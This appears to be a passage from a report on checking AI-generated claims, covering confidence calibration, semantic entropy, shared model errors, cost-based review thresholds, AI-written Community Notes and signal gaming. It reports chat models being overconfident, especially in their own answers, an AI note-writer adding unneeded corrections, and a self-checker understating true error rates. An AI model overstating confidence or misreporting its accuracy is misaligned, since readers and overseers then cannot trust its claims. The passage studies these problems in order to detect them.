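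A model that does well on one test may do badly on an unfamiliar task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of how six frontier models misjudge authors' ages, the stated confidence of five models was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong, and it depended mostly on which model had answered.

### The probability of the words

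A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and choosing among the likely ones, so it automatically produces a measure of confidence. Reading this measure takes almost no extra computation, but many commercial services don't provide it.

The training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant makes these probabilities less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the raw and chat versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. The average gap between probability and accuracy was 4 to 10 percentage points for the raw versions and 11 to 42 points for the chat versions used in the normal chat format, although the chat versions answered slightly more questions correctly.

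They also asked the chat models to rate a given answer, presenting it either as the model's own or as the user's. The models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Pasting a model's answer in as if someone else had written it is therefore a better way to get the model's opinion of it. This improved calibration and takes no retraining.

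### How readers respond to hedged and confident wording

Most readers never see a confidence percentage, so they judge by the wording. The default AI answers collected for an experiment in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) contained no hedges such as "might" or "possibly". In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, described by UC Irvine (2025), people generally overestimated how accurate chatbots' answers were.

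Adding hedges makes readers more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and others in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" lowered readers' confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but did not improve their accuracy. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their own decisions was about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Whether the AI was right made a difference of only about 0.14 points. A hedge is useful only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong, and readers can't tell from one answer whether it does.

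### Semantic entropy

A model that is guessing tends to give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues give the example of a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They call claims that are wrong and arbitrary in this way "confabulations".

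Simply counting identical answers would exaggerate the disagreement, because "In 1932" and "It opened in 1932" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with its usual randomness switched on.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another can do this.
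3. Divide the size of each group by the number of answers to get its share, *p*.
4. Add up −*p* ln *p* over all the groups, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a bridge opened.

| Size of each group | −*p* ln *p* for each group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.36 | 1.09 |
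| Ten groups of 1 | 10 × 0.23 | 2.30 |

If a model's ten answers are 1932 eight times and two other years once each, they score 0.64. If the answers split four, three and three, they score 1.09, and the model is more likely to be guessing. The highest possible score depends on the number of answers, so *HalluScan* (2026) divides each score by that maximum, which turns 0.64 into 0.28 and 1.09 into 0.47.

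All the answers to a question share one score. In the second row, the eight matching answers and the two odd ones all get 0.64. To check a claim in an existing text, a filter can turn the claim into a question or compare it with fresh answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares the claim with 25 new answers, sorting them by whether they support it, contradict it or do neither. If all 25 contradicted the claim, they would form a single group and score zero, just as if they had all supported it. The filter therefore also has to check which group the answers fall into.

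*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that when the method came out in 2024, it detected errors in both short answers and longer texts better than confidence based on word probabilities did. Its main drawback was the extra computation. Generating ten answers takes nine more model runs than generating one, and grouping them takes up to 45 pairwise comparisons.

Researchers have since found ways to cut the cost:

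- *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a statistical estimate that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance, or about six instead of ten.
- Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, simulated stopping as soon as the answers reached a consensus. This took an average of 19.8 answers instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong just as often.
- *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a classifier that estimates the entropy from the model's internal activity during a single run. It needs no extra answers but detects errors less well than methods costing ten times as much.

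### When the model repeats the same falsehood

Semantic entropy can't catch an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar acknowledged this when the paper came out, telling the University of Oxford (2024) that "this new method won't catch" consistent mistakes. A model may repeat a common misconception from its training data in every answer, which gives a semantic entropy of zero.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They took wrong answers from four open models on science and trivia questions and asked each question 15 more times. If all 16 answers meant the same thing, they classed the error as self-consistent, and otherwise as inconsistent. They then used AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, to measure how well several methods separated each kind of error from correct answers.

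| Method | AUC on errors that varied | AUC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, and reading the probability of "True" | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same classifier, plus one on a second model's activity | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

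The classifiers in the table were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other. Semantic entropy often did worse than guessing on self-consistent errors because a model sometimes varies its answer to a question it got right, which gives the correct answer a higher entropy score than a false answer the model repeats.

Larger models made fewer errors that varied across repeated answers to the same question, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. Semantic entropy may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

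Ding's results suggest the same. They come from 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions. The majority answer to those questions was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% across all the questions, so high agreement made little difference. Treating low agreement as a flag gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.7 for GPT-4.1 and about 2.3 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which agreed with itself less often.

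Some of the agreement came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the order of the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that it had been choosing partly by position. These are difficult questions and fairly old models, so the error rates would be lower in everyday use. But Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar pattern in a smaller test. At least 80% of its answers agreed on 88% of the questions, and it got 36% of those questions wrong.

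### When different models agree

Asking a second model should expose errors that only the first one makes. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors made by Qwen2.5 14B. When two models contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so disagreement is a good reason to check a claim. Agreement is weaker evidence that the claim is true, because models often make the same mistakes.

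*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

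The 60% and the 9.6% are compatible because the two studies counted differently. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also included questions that the second model got right, and they counted a mistake as shared only if the second model made it every time.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then

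share accepted by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would both accept 8.8%, more than twice as many.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models and found that, on average, 13.3% of false claims were accepted by both models. They then replaced the models' answers with the verdicts of classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Choosing the two models from different families cut the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims accepted by both fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. A more accurate second model may therefore help more than one from a different company.

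Adding more models has the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and used a standard formula to work out how many independent votes they were worth:

effective votes = number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the errors are debatable, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed.

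Models also tend to agree on wrong answers to factual questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted.

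Voting can still work if the models fail on different questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that consensus among independently trained models can beat specially trained graders at picking correct solutions to reasoning problems, and that this depends on the models' errors being uncorrelated. Anyone building a filter can measure how correlated the errors are on a few hundred claims whose truth is known before paying for a panel.

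### Reading the model's internal activity

A classifier that reads a language model's internal activity can look for false answers, in addition to AI writing, if it is trained on examples of right and wrong answers.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) found that a logistic regression on a model's internal activity was enough to detect hallucinated answers, reaching an AUC of 0.952 on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Nearly all the information lay in one direction, the difference between the average activity for hallucinated and correct answers, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. However, the paper used controlled pairs of examples, which are easier to separate than a mixed stream of claims.

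These classifiers do less well on subjects that weren't in their training data. Gorbett and colleagues trained one to find false claims that two models both accept. Its AUC was 0.82 on familiar sets of statements but 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

Reading internal activity also requires access to the model itself, which only the developer has for Claude, GPT or Gemini. *Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids this by feeding the finished answer to a separate open model and reading that model's activity. The classifier that reads the activity takes under half a millisecond, though running the open model takes longer. The method tests whether an answer is faithful to a given passage, so it is an alternative to asking a language model whether the passage supports a claim.

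### Cost, access and the errors each signal misses

| Signal | What the user needs | Extra cost per claim | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Any access to the model | One short question | Confident mistakes, especially on hard questions |
| Probability of the words | A service that shares the probabilities | Almost nothing | Fluent mistakes, especially by chat models |
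| Semantic entropy | Permission to ask the question repeatedly | Roughly 5 to 15 model runs, plus grouping | Falsehoods repeated every time |
| A second model | Access to another model | One model run or more | Mistakes the two models share |
| Internal activity | The model's internals and labelled examples | Almost nothing after training | Mistakes unlike the training examples |

A reader who has only the text can't use most of these signals. They can ask a chatbot about the claim, but its confidence reflects its own knowledge, not that of the model or person who wrote the text. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about using an open model in place of a closed one. The reader can look up a site's domain rating or a cited title in seconds, whoever wrote the text.

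For a company that runs its own chatbot, the model's confidence and its agreement with itself are most useful for checking claims without a citation, such as the year a bridge opened. These claims have no reference to look up, and a site's domain rating would be the same whichever year the chatbot gave. If the chatbot has made up a reference, asking for it ten times might also reveal this, but a database lookup would be faster.

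Confidence is a poor check on deliberate falsehoods. If a person asks a model to write up an invented story, the model may assign its words high probability because they fit the instructions. Confidence and self-agreement also mislead about recent events. A model that finished training before a bridge opened may give a different year each time it is asked when the bridge opened, so semantic entropy would flag a correct news report.

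## Putting the checks in order and setting thresholds

No check described so far settles a claim, so anyone running a filter has to decide which checks to run, in what order, and when to accept a claim without more checks. These decisions depend mostly on the resources another check would use and how much damage a wrong claim would do.

### The rule for a single claim

It pays to check further when

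chance that the claim is wrong × loss from accepting a wrong claim > cost of checking

Suppose a person can review a claim for $2 and a wrong claim does $50 of damage. The two sides are equal at 2 / 50, so a claim is worth reviewing if it has more than a 4% chance of being wrong. The threshold moves a long way with the stakes, as these made-up amounts show:

| Claim | Loss if wrong | Cost of checking | Check if the chance of error is above |
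|---|---|---|---|
| A fact in a trade newsletter | $50 | $2 (an editor) | 4% |
| A drug dose in a medical answer | $10,000 | $20 (a pharmacist) | 0.2% |
| Film trivia in a casual chat | $0.50 | $2 (an editor) | Never |
| The same film trivia | $0.50 | $0.01 (a language model) | 2% |

*Grading the Graders* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that check their own output. It treats a self-check as fine for a tool that drafts low-stakes summaries but not for one that writes hospital discharge summaries.

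The rule assumes that the review finds every error. If it finds 80% of them, it prevents $40 of the $50 loss on average, and the threshold rises to 5%.

Review also isn't worth its cost when a claim is very likely to be wrong. If rejecting a good claim loses $10, a $2 review is worthwhile only if the claim has more than a 20% chance of being good. With these amounts, a filter should accept claims with less than a 4% chance of being wrong, reject those with more than an 80% chance, and send the rest to a person.

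The loss from an error is usually the hardest number to estimate. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied when a content moderation system should pass a model's decision to a person. They estimated the cost of review from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave. Review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so by the simple rule a person should check a decision only when the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. Their own formula subtracts the loss for each missed error and also adds it back for each caught one, which counts the loss twice and halves the threshold. Neither version includes harm to the people who see the content.

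Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to treat a patient who may have tuberculosis. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, found that the calculated harms of the disease and the treatment justify treating at a probability of about 2–3%, but most physicians said they would want 20–50%. Physicians may feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent, and an editor may feel the same about deleting a true claim. Writing down the estimated harms at least lets colleagues argue about them.

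### Which check goes first, and when to stop

A filter usually accepts a claim only if no check flags it, so it can stop checking at the first flag. For this case, Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, gives a rule for the cheapest order. Run the checks in rising order of

cost of the check / chance that it flags the claim

The cheaper check doesn't always go first. A check that costs $0.001 per claim but flags one claim in 10,000 costs $10 per flag, while a model that costs $0.01 per claim and flags one in seven costs about $0.07 per flag.

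The rule holds only if the checks' results are independent. If they aren't, finding the best order is computationally hard in general. But a filter with four checks has only 24 possible orders, so its builder can try them all on past claims.

Citation checks usually run rule-based tools before language models. *HALLMARK* (2026), a comparison of citation checkers, found that language models cost about 100 times as much as rule-based tools. Letting a model make several lookups multiplied its cost by another two to five without a matching gain in accuracy. It concludes that language models are worth paying for only where bad references are common or people review the flagged references.

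Checking should stop when no result of the next check could change the decision. For example, if a model catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 8% of supported ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a claim is unsupported by 10, and a pass multiplies them by about 0.22. If claims go to human review when their chance of being unsupported is above 4%, the model is useful only for claims that start between about 0.4% and 16%. The filter can accept claims below that range without running the model, because even a flag would leave them under 4%. Claims above it should go straight to a person, because even a pass would leave them over 4%.

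### A worked stream

Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 claims with citations, and the cited sources don't support 1,000 of them. The figures here are illustrative. A link check costs $0.001 per claim and flags 10% of the bad claims and 2% of the good ones. A language model then judges whether the cited sources support the remaining claims, at $0.01 per claim. It flags 80% of the remaining bad claims and 8% of the remaining good ones. People review every flagged claim, at $2 each, and make no mistakes.

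| Step | Claims checked | Cost | Bad claims flagged | Good claims flagged | Bad claims not yet flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link check | 10,000 | $10 | 100 | 180 | 900 |
| Model judges support | 9,720 | $97 | 720 | 706 | 180 |
| People review the flags | 1,706 | $3,412 | | | 180 |

Running the filter costs about $3,520 and lets 180 bad claims through. At $50 each, those do $9,000 of damage, bringing the overall cost to about $12,500. Having people review everything would cost $20,000, and accepting everything would do $50,000 of damage. A claim that passes both checks has a 2.2% chance of being bad, which is under the 4% threshold, so it makes sense to stop checking there.

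Human review accounts for 97% of the spending on checks. Halving the price of the model would save $49, while halving the number of good claims it wrongly flags would save about $706. The order of the two automatic checks hardly matters here, since running the model first would add only about a dollar.

Real prices are close to the one in the example. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared two models' verdicts with human labels on the same 495 claims, each paired with a source document. GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per 1,000 claims. Jev, a commercial model that returns only a verdict and a probability, cost about $0.05.

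Astra and Jev had nearly equal average scores but made different errors. Astra let through 14% of the unsupported claims and Jev 23%. Judging from the reported counts, Astra also rejected more of the supported claims, about 27% compared with Jev's 18%.

If the example used these error rates, choosing Astra over Jev would add about $1,730 in fees and reviews and prevent about $4,090 of damage. Jev would be the better choice if a wrong claim did less than about $21 of damage. Both models wrongly flagged far more than the example's 8% of good claims, though the test claims came from research collections and may be harder than ordinary ones.

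Do Rosario and Atef also combined the models, accepting Jev's verdict when it was confident and sending the claim to Astra otherwise. This cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims and let through 19% of the unsupported ones. Sending Astra the same share of claims at random did about as well, so Jev's confidence was little help in finding its mistakes in this test.

### Setting the cut-offs

Many systems set one cut-off on a cheap model's score for accepting and another for rejecting, and send everything in between to an expensive model. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, studied four such systems that sort documents. For each, they compared the largest saving that the cheap model's scores would have allowed at a given accuracy with the saving the system achieved. A filter needs a better cheap model if the possible saving is small, and better cut-offs if only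 the achieved saving is small.

Whoever sets the cut-offs has to measure their accuracy on different labelled claims from the ones used to choose them. Do Rosario and Atef's combined system scored 75.8% when they chose and tested the cut-off on the same claims, but 74.1% when they used separate claims. This test is needed even when a system's makers guarantee its accuracy. *ACTIS* (2026) audited several systems with such guarantees on 42 tasks and found that the promised accuracy often did not hold.

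### Why each check should catch different errors

In the example stream, the model caught 80% of the bad claims that the link check had missed. If the same model or a closely related one had written the claims, it might accept its own mistakes, since models tend to share errors, and catch only, say, 50%.

| | Model catches 80% | Model catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Claims people review | 1,706 | 1,436 |
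| Spending on checks | $3,519 | $2,978 |
| Bad claims let through | 180 | 450 |
| Damage at $50 each | $9,000 | $22,500 |
| Spending plus damage | $12,519 | $25,478 |
| Chance that a passed claim is bad | 2.2% | 5.3% |

The worse filter costs more overall than reviewing everything by hand, though a manager who watched only spending would prefer it for its smaller bill. A claim that passes it still has a 5.3% chance of being bad, so by the 4% rule people should review those claims too.

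Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how often a model acting as checker accepts wrong answers to maths problems when it isn't given the correct ones. GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a very small model but 55% of those from a model 28 times larger, probably because the larger model's mistakes were more convincing.

A stronger checker, GPT-4.1, accepted only about 5% of a mid-sized model's wrong answers on harder problems. But it flagged 46% of all answers when 39% were wrong, so it also sent many correct answers for an expensive second check.

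Checks are more likely to miss different errors if they use different information. A link check depends on a web server's reply, a domain rating on a publisher's record, and a support check on the text of the cited page. Asking the same model twice with different instructions adds much less information. The simplest way to test a second check is to take bad claims, as identified by people, that the first check missed and count how many the second one catches.

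### What to do with a flagged claim

In the first version of the worked stream, 886 of the 1,706 flagged claims are good, so whatever the filter does with them affects more good claims than bad ones.

| Action | Effect on a bad claim | Effect on a claim flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| Hold it for review | Nobody sees it unless a reviewer makes a mistake | It appears late |
| Label it | Readers see it with a warning | Readers may distrust it without reason |
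| Lower it in a ranking | Fewer people see it | It loses readers, and its author may never learn why |
| Return it to the writer | The writer has to fix it or drop it | The writer spends some time supplying evidence |
| Reject it | It disappears | It is lost unless someone appeals |

Rejecting every flagged claim without review would save $3,412 but lose 886 good claims, a saving of about $3.85 per good claim lost. Review is worthwhile if a good claim is worth more than that to the publisher.

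Holding a claim works best when a delay does little harm, as with a journal article. It also suits medical advice, where a wrong answer can do more damage than a late one. News loses value quickly, so labeling a claim may be better than holding it.

A label should describe what the check found. The browser assistant that Milner and colleagues built for journalists shows a "Warning" when a site is listed as unreliable, and only a "Mention" when the site has come up in a fact-check. It doesn't give a verdict on the claim itself. Labels also need to appear early. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites earlier research finding that users' correction notes on X typically appear after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened.

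Returning a claim to its writer is a good option when the citation is missing or weak. Wiki Education, for example, asks writers to quote the passage that supports each claim. Returning claims also works with AI writers. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies a feature on X in which a language model drafts a note and human contributors rate it and give feedback.

Only checks with few false alarms should lower a claim's ranking, because nobody tells the author and mistakes are therefore hard to correct. Outright rejection is best kept for faults that the author could easily disprove if the check were wrong, such as a reference that no database, publisher or journal archive lists.

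### Sampling the claims that passed

Someone also has to check a random sample of the claims that passed, because reviewing flagged claims doesn't show how many bad claims got through.

In the worked example, 8,294 claims pass, and reviewing a random 300 of them costs $600. If six are bad, the estimated share of bad claims is 2%, with a likely range of about 1% to 4%, or roughly 80 to 350 missed claims. With the weaker model, a sample of 300 would contain about 16 bad claims, enough to show that something was wrong. If a sample contained no bad claims, the true share could be as high as about 1%.

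The reviewer has to use a better method than the filter did, preferably opening the cited source, because asking the same model again would mostly repeat its mistakes. Rajput and colleagues showed how misleading it can be to measure errors with the same checker. They repeatedly retrained a small model on corrections of the answers its checker had rejected. Measured by the checker, the error rate of the system's output stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single training run, but the gap is too large to be an accident.

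*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes a method that sends uncertain answers to an expensive checker, along with a small random share of the answers it has already accepted or rejected. Without that random share, a cut-off that is too lenient could keep letting wrong answers through undetected.

A filter can sample some groups more heavily than others if it weights the results to correct for this. Suppose it samples one in ten of the claims that barely passed and one in 50 of those that passed easily. Each bad claim found in the first sample then counts as ten, and each one found in the second counts as 50.

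### Community Notes written by AI

X's Community Notes system runs AI-written claims through a series of checks, ending with ratings by people. Users propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and since September 2025 outside developers have been able to run AI programs that propose notes too. Other users rate the notes, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

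Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built such a program and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It worked on posts that users had already flagged as possibly misleading:

1. Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence.
2. GPT-5 mini decided whether to write a note. It declined for 29.0% of posts because they were unlikely to seem misleading, and for 6.9% because there was too little evidence.
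3. GPT-5 mini wrote the note.
4. Software checked that the links worked, that the note was short enough, and that it addressed the post's claims without giving opinions.
5. Users rated the note.

The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 users.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
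|---|---|---|
| Average share of "helpful" ratings from left-leaning raters | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| The same from neutral raters | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| The same from right-leaning raters | 73.1% | 67.5% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Notes shown publicly | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes that the system classed as not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Raters liked the AI notes more than the human ones, but X showed a smaller share of them. Timing probably explains much of the gap. The program could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes often came later and collected fewer ratings, and the scoring system marks down notes with few ratings. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X showed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones.

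Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18), but the share that would have been shown did not differ significantly. They also compared the original scores of AI and human notes on the same post. The AI note scored higher in 52.3% of the pairs, but only 46.4% when each post counted equally. AI notes therefore have a clearer advantage in ratings than in being shown to people.

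The program's most distinctive fault was correcting things that didn't need it. When raters found fault with a note, they tagged the AI's notes as "not needed" 36.6% of the time and the human notes 25.7% of the time. The AI's unneeded notes often came from taking a joke or an opinion literally. An accuracy check would miss this problem.

The ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, not whether it was true. Critical raters called the AI and human notes incorrect about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%). X also labels AI notes, so raters knew which ones they were. Li and Bakker tested only one program, which they had built themselves, so the results may not hold for others.

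X's own team runs a much larger program, which Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe. It filters posts before writing anything. These are the figures for its largest feed in four weeks of June 2026:

| Stage | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts in the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed by a small model that predicts whether a post will get a helpful note | 116,649 |
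| AI drafted a note | 76,787 |
| Note passed the other automatic checks and went to raters | 8,981 |
| Note shown publicly | 946 |

The program also deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. Across all feeds, it produced 52% of the notes shown on X in that period while using 22% of the ratings, so it saves volunteers a lot of time.

The small first model removes 83% of the posts, including some that deserved a note. The feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which a human-written note was eventually shown, and 55.8% remained after the small model, so it dropped about a quarter of those in the feed. Miller and colleagues could measure this because people can write notes on any post, including those the program skipped. The measure leaves out misleading posts that never received a successful note, and estimating their number would require checking a random sample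 of the skipped posts.

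## Keeping the checks working as writers adapt

A filter's thresholds are based on error rates that reflect how writers behaved when the rates were measured. Writers who learn what the filter looks for can change their texts, and AI makes that easy. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in the economy tend to break down once a central bank uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

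The form on which curl asked reporters to declare AI use is a small example, since they soon stopped admitting it.

### Why some signals last

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when a signal can stay reliable under this pressure. In Spence's model, able workers produce 2 units of value and others produce 1, but employers can't tell them apart, so they pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs able workers 0.5 and others 1, because the others find studying harder.

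Suppose employers require 1.5 units of education. An able worker spends 0.75 to earn 1 more, which is worthwhile. The others would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so they don't bother. Education then separates the two groups even if it teaches nothing useful. Any signal works this way as long as

cost of earning it honestly < what it brings < cost of faking it

If education cost both groups almost nothing, everyone would get it and employers would learn nothing from it. Spinellis, in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, argues that AI has made reference lists uninformative in the same way. A long list used to show that the author had studied the literature, but now anyone can get one by asking a chatbot. Spinellis wants conferences and journals to require fewer references, each tied to a claim, along with an archived record of an AI-assisted literature search. That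 record would help a reviewer judge whether the work is new, but it would reveal little about the author's effort, since AI can produce it easily too.

### Which checks are cheap to imitate

The costs below are rough judgements.

| Family | Signal | Cost of earning it | Cost of faking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A notice that an expert reviewed the page | The expert's time | One typed sentence |
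| Source | A good domain rating | Years of careful publishing | Years, or the price of a respected site |
| Citation | A long, well-formatted reference list | Weeks of reading | Seconds |
| Citation | A quoted passage that supports the claim | Minutes | High, unless the faker also controls the source |
| Style | Prose that sounds human | Nothing for most people | One more instruction to the model |
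| Model confidence | High stated confidence | Knowing the answer | Nothing |
| Model confidence | The same answer every time | Knowing the answer | Retraining the model, or filling its search results with copies |

Style is the easiest to change. Lai cites a 2023 study by Wu, Guo and Hooi in which restyling false news lowered detectors' F1 scores by up to 38%.

A good domain rating is hard to earn, but someone can acquire one by buying a site that already has it. In 2024 *Wired* reported that an entrepreneur had bought the lapsed web address of The Hairpin, a respected American blog, and filled it with AI-written articles. Ratings should therefore be dated, and cancelled when a site changes owner.

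A fabricated citation can look real even if nobody meant to deceive. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classified 100 fabricated citations from papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference after three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Of these citations, 29% used an identifier from another work, so they would pass a check that only tests whether the identifier opens.

Lookups may also become less useful because references are getting better. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, took 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI tools that search academic papers and cite what they find. A checking service flagged seven as especially suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty details. If most authors switch to such tools, the existence of a reference will indicate which software an author used but not whether she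 read the paper, so filters will have to rely mostly on the support check.

### Authority made for AI systems

In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) put 100 common health questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro on 11 January 2026 and recorded features of the 615 pages it cited, including any notice that a medical professional had reviewed the page.

| Type of site | Share of citations | Pages with a medical-review notice |
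|---|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 30.6% | 49.5% |
| Government | 19.3% | 13.4% |
| Commercial health sites | 12.4% | 71.1% |
| Professional practices | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| Encyclopedias | 10.7% | 1.5% |
| Peer-reviewed journals | 5.7% | 11.4% |

A filter that required the notice would keep about 54 of the 76 commercial pages but only 16 of the 119 government ones. Commercial sites were also twice as likely as journals (86.8% against 42.9%) to include schema markup, hidden labels that help software read a page.

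Many of the notices may be honest, and Jacques and colleagues didn't test whether the pages were accurate. They also had no sample of pages that ChatGPT had passed over, so we can't tell from the figures whether a notice helps a page get cited. Three-quarters of the citations went to established institutions, which rarely displayed such notices outside medicine, so reputation probably mattered more. The study is a snapshot meant as a baseline for measuring later changes.

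Businesses already sell ways to make pages more attractive to AI search, often called generative engine optimisation. In the experiment that popularised the term, Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote web pages in several ways and measured how prominently AI answers used them. Adding quotations, statistics and references raised a page's visibility by up to 40%, while repeating search keywords, an old trick for search engines, did little. Readers take the same additions as signs of careful work, and a model can insert them in seconds. The experiment didn't test whether better-supported pages gained more than others.

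Some networks of sites seem to have been built mainly for machines to read. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites in dozens of languages, republishes millions of articles a year on pages that few people visit. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found disinformation in 5% of the answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%. NewsGuard had chosen claims the network was known to spread, which probably explains much of the gap. The references appeared mostly on subjects that better sources had hardly covered, so Alyukov and colleagues blamed a shortage of good information more than manipulation of the models.

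A filter should count copies of a story as one source, since models tend to treat repetition as confirmation. It should be stricter with claims that only unrated sites support.

### When skipping the check stops paying

Another approach is to make carelessness expensive. Consider an author who has a chatbot write her reference list and can either check it or submit it as it is. Skipping the check stops paying when

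*h* × *q* × *s* × *F* > *g*

Here *h* is the chance that the list holds a fake, *q* the chance that someone audits it, *s* the chance that the audit catches a fake (its sensitivity), *F* the penalty and *g* the effort saved. The left side is her expected penalty. The formula assumes that her own check would find every fake and that she cares only about effort and penalties.

Suppose she has 40 references and needs three minutes for each, so *g* is two hours. The list has a 10% chance of holding a fake, the journal audits 20% of submissions, and an audit catches 80% of lists with fakes. She would give 100 hours of work to avoid the penalty. The expected penalty is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.80 × 100 = 1.6 hours, so skipping pays. These numbers are made up, but they show what each change would do:

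| Change | Expected penalty | Effort saved by skipping | Does skipping pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
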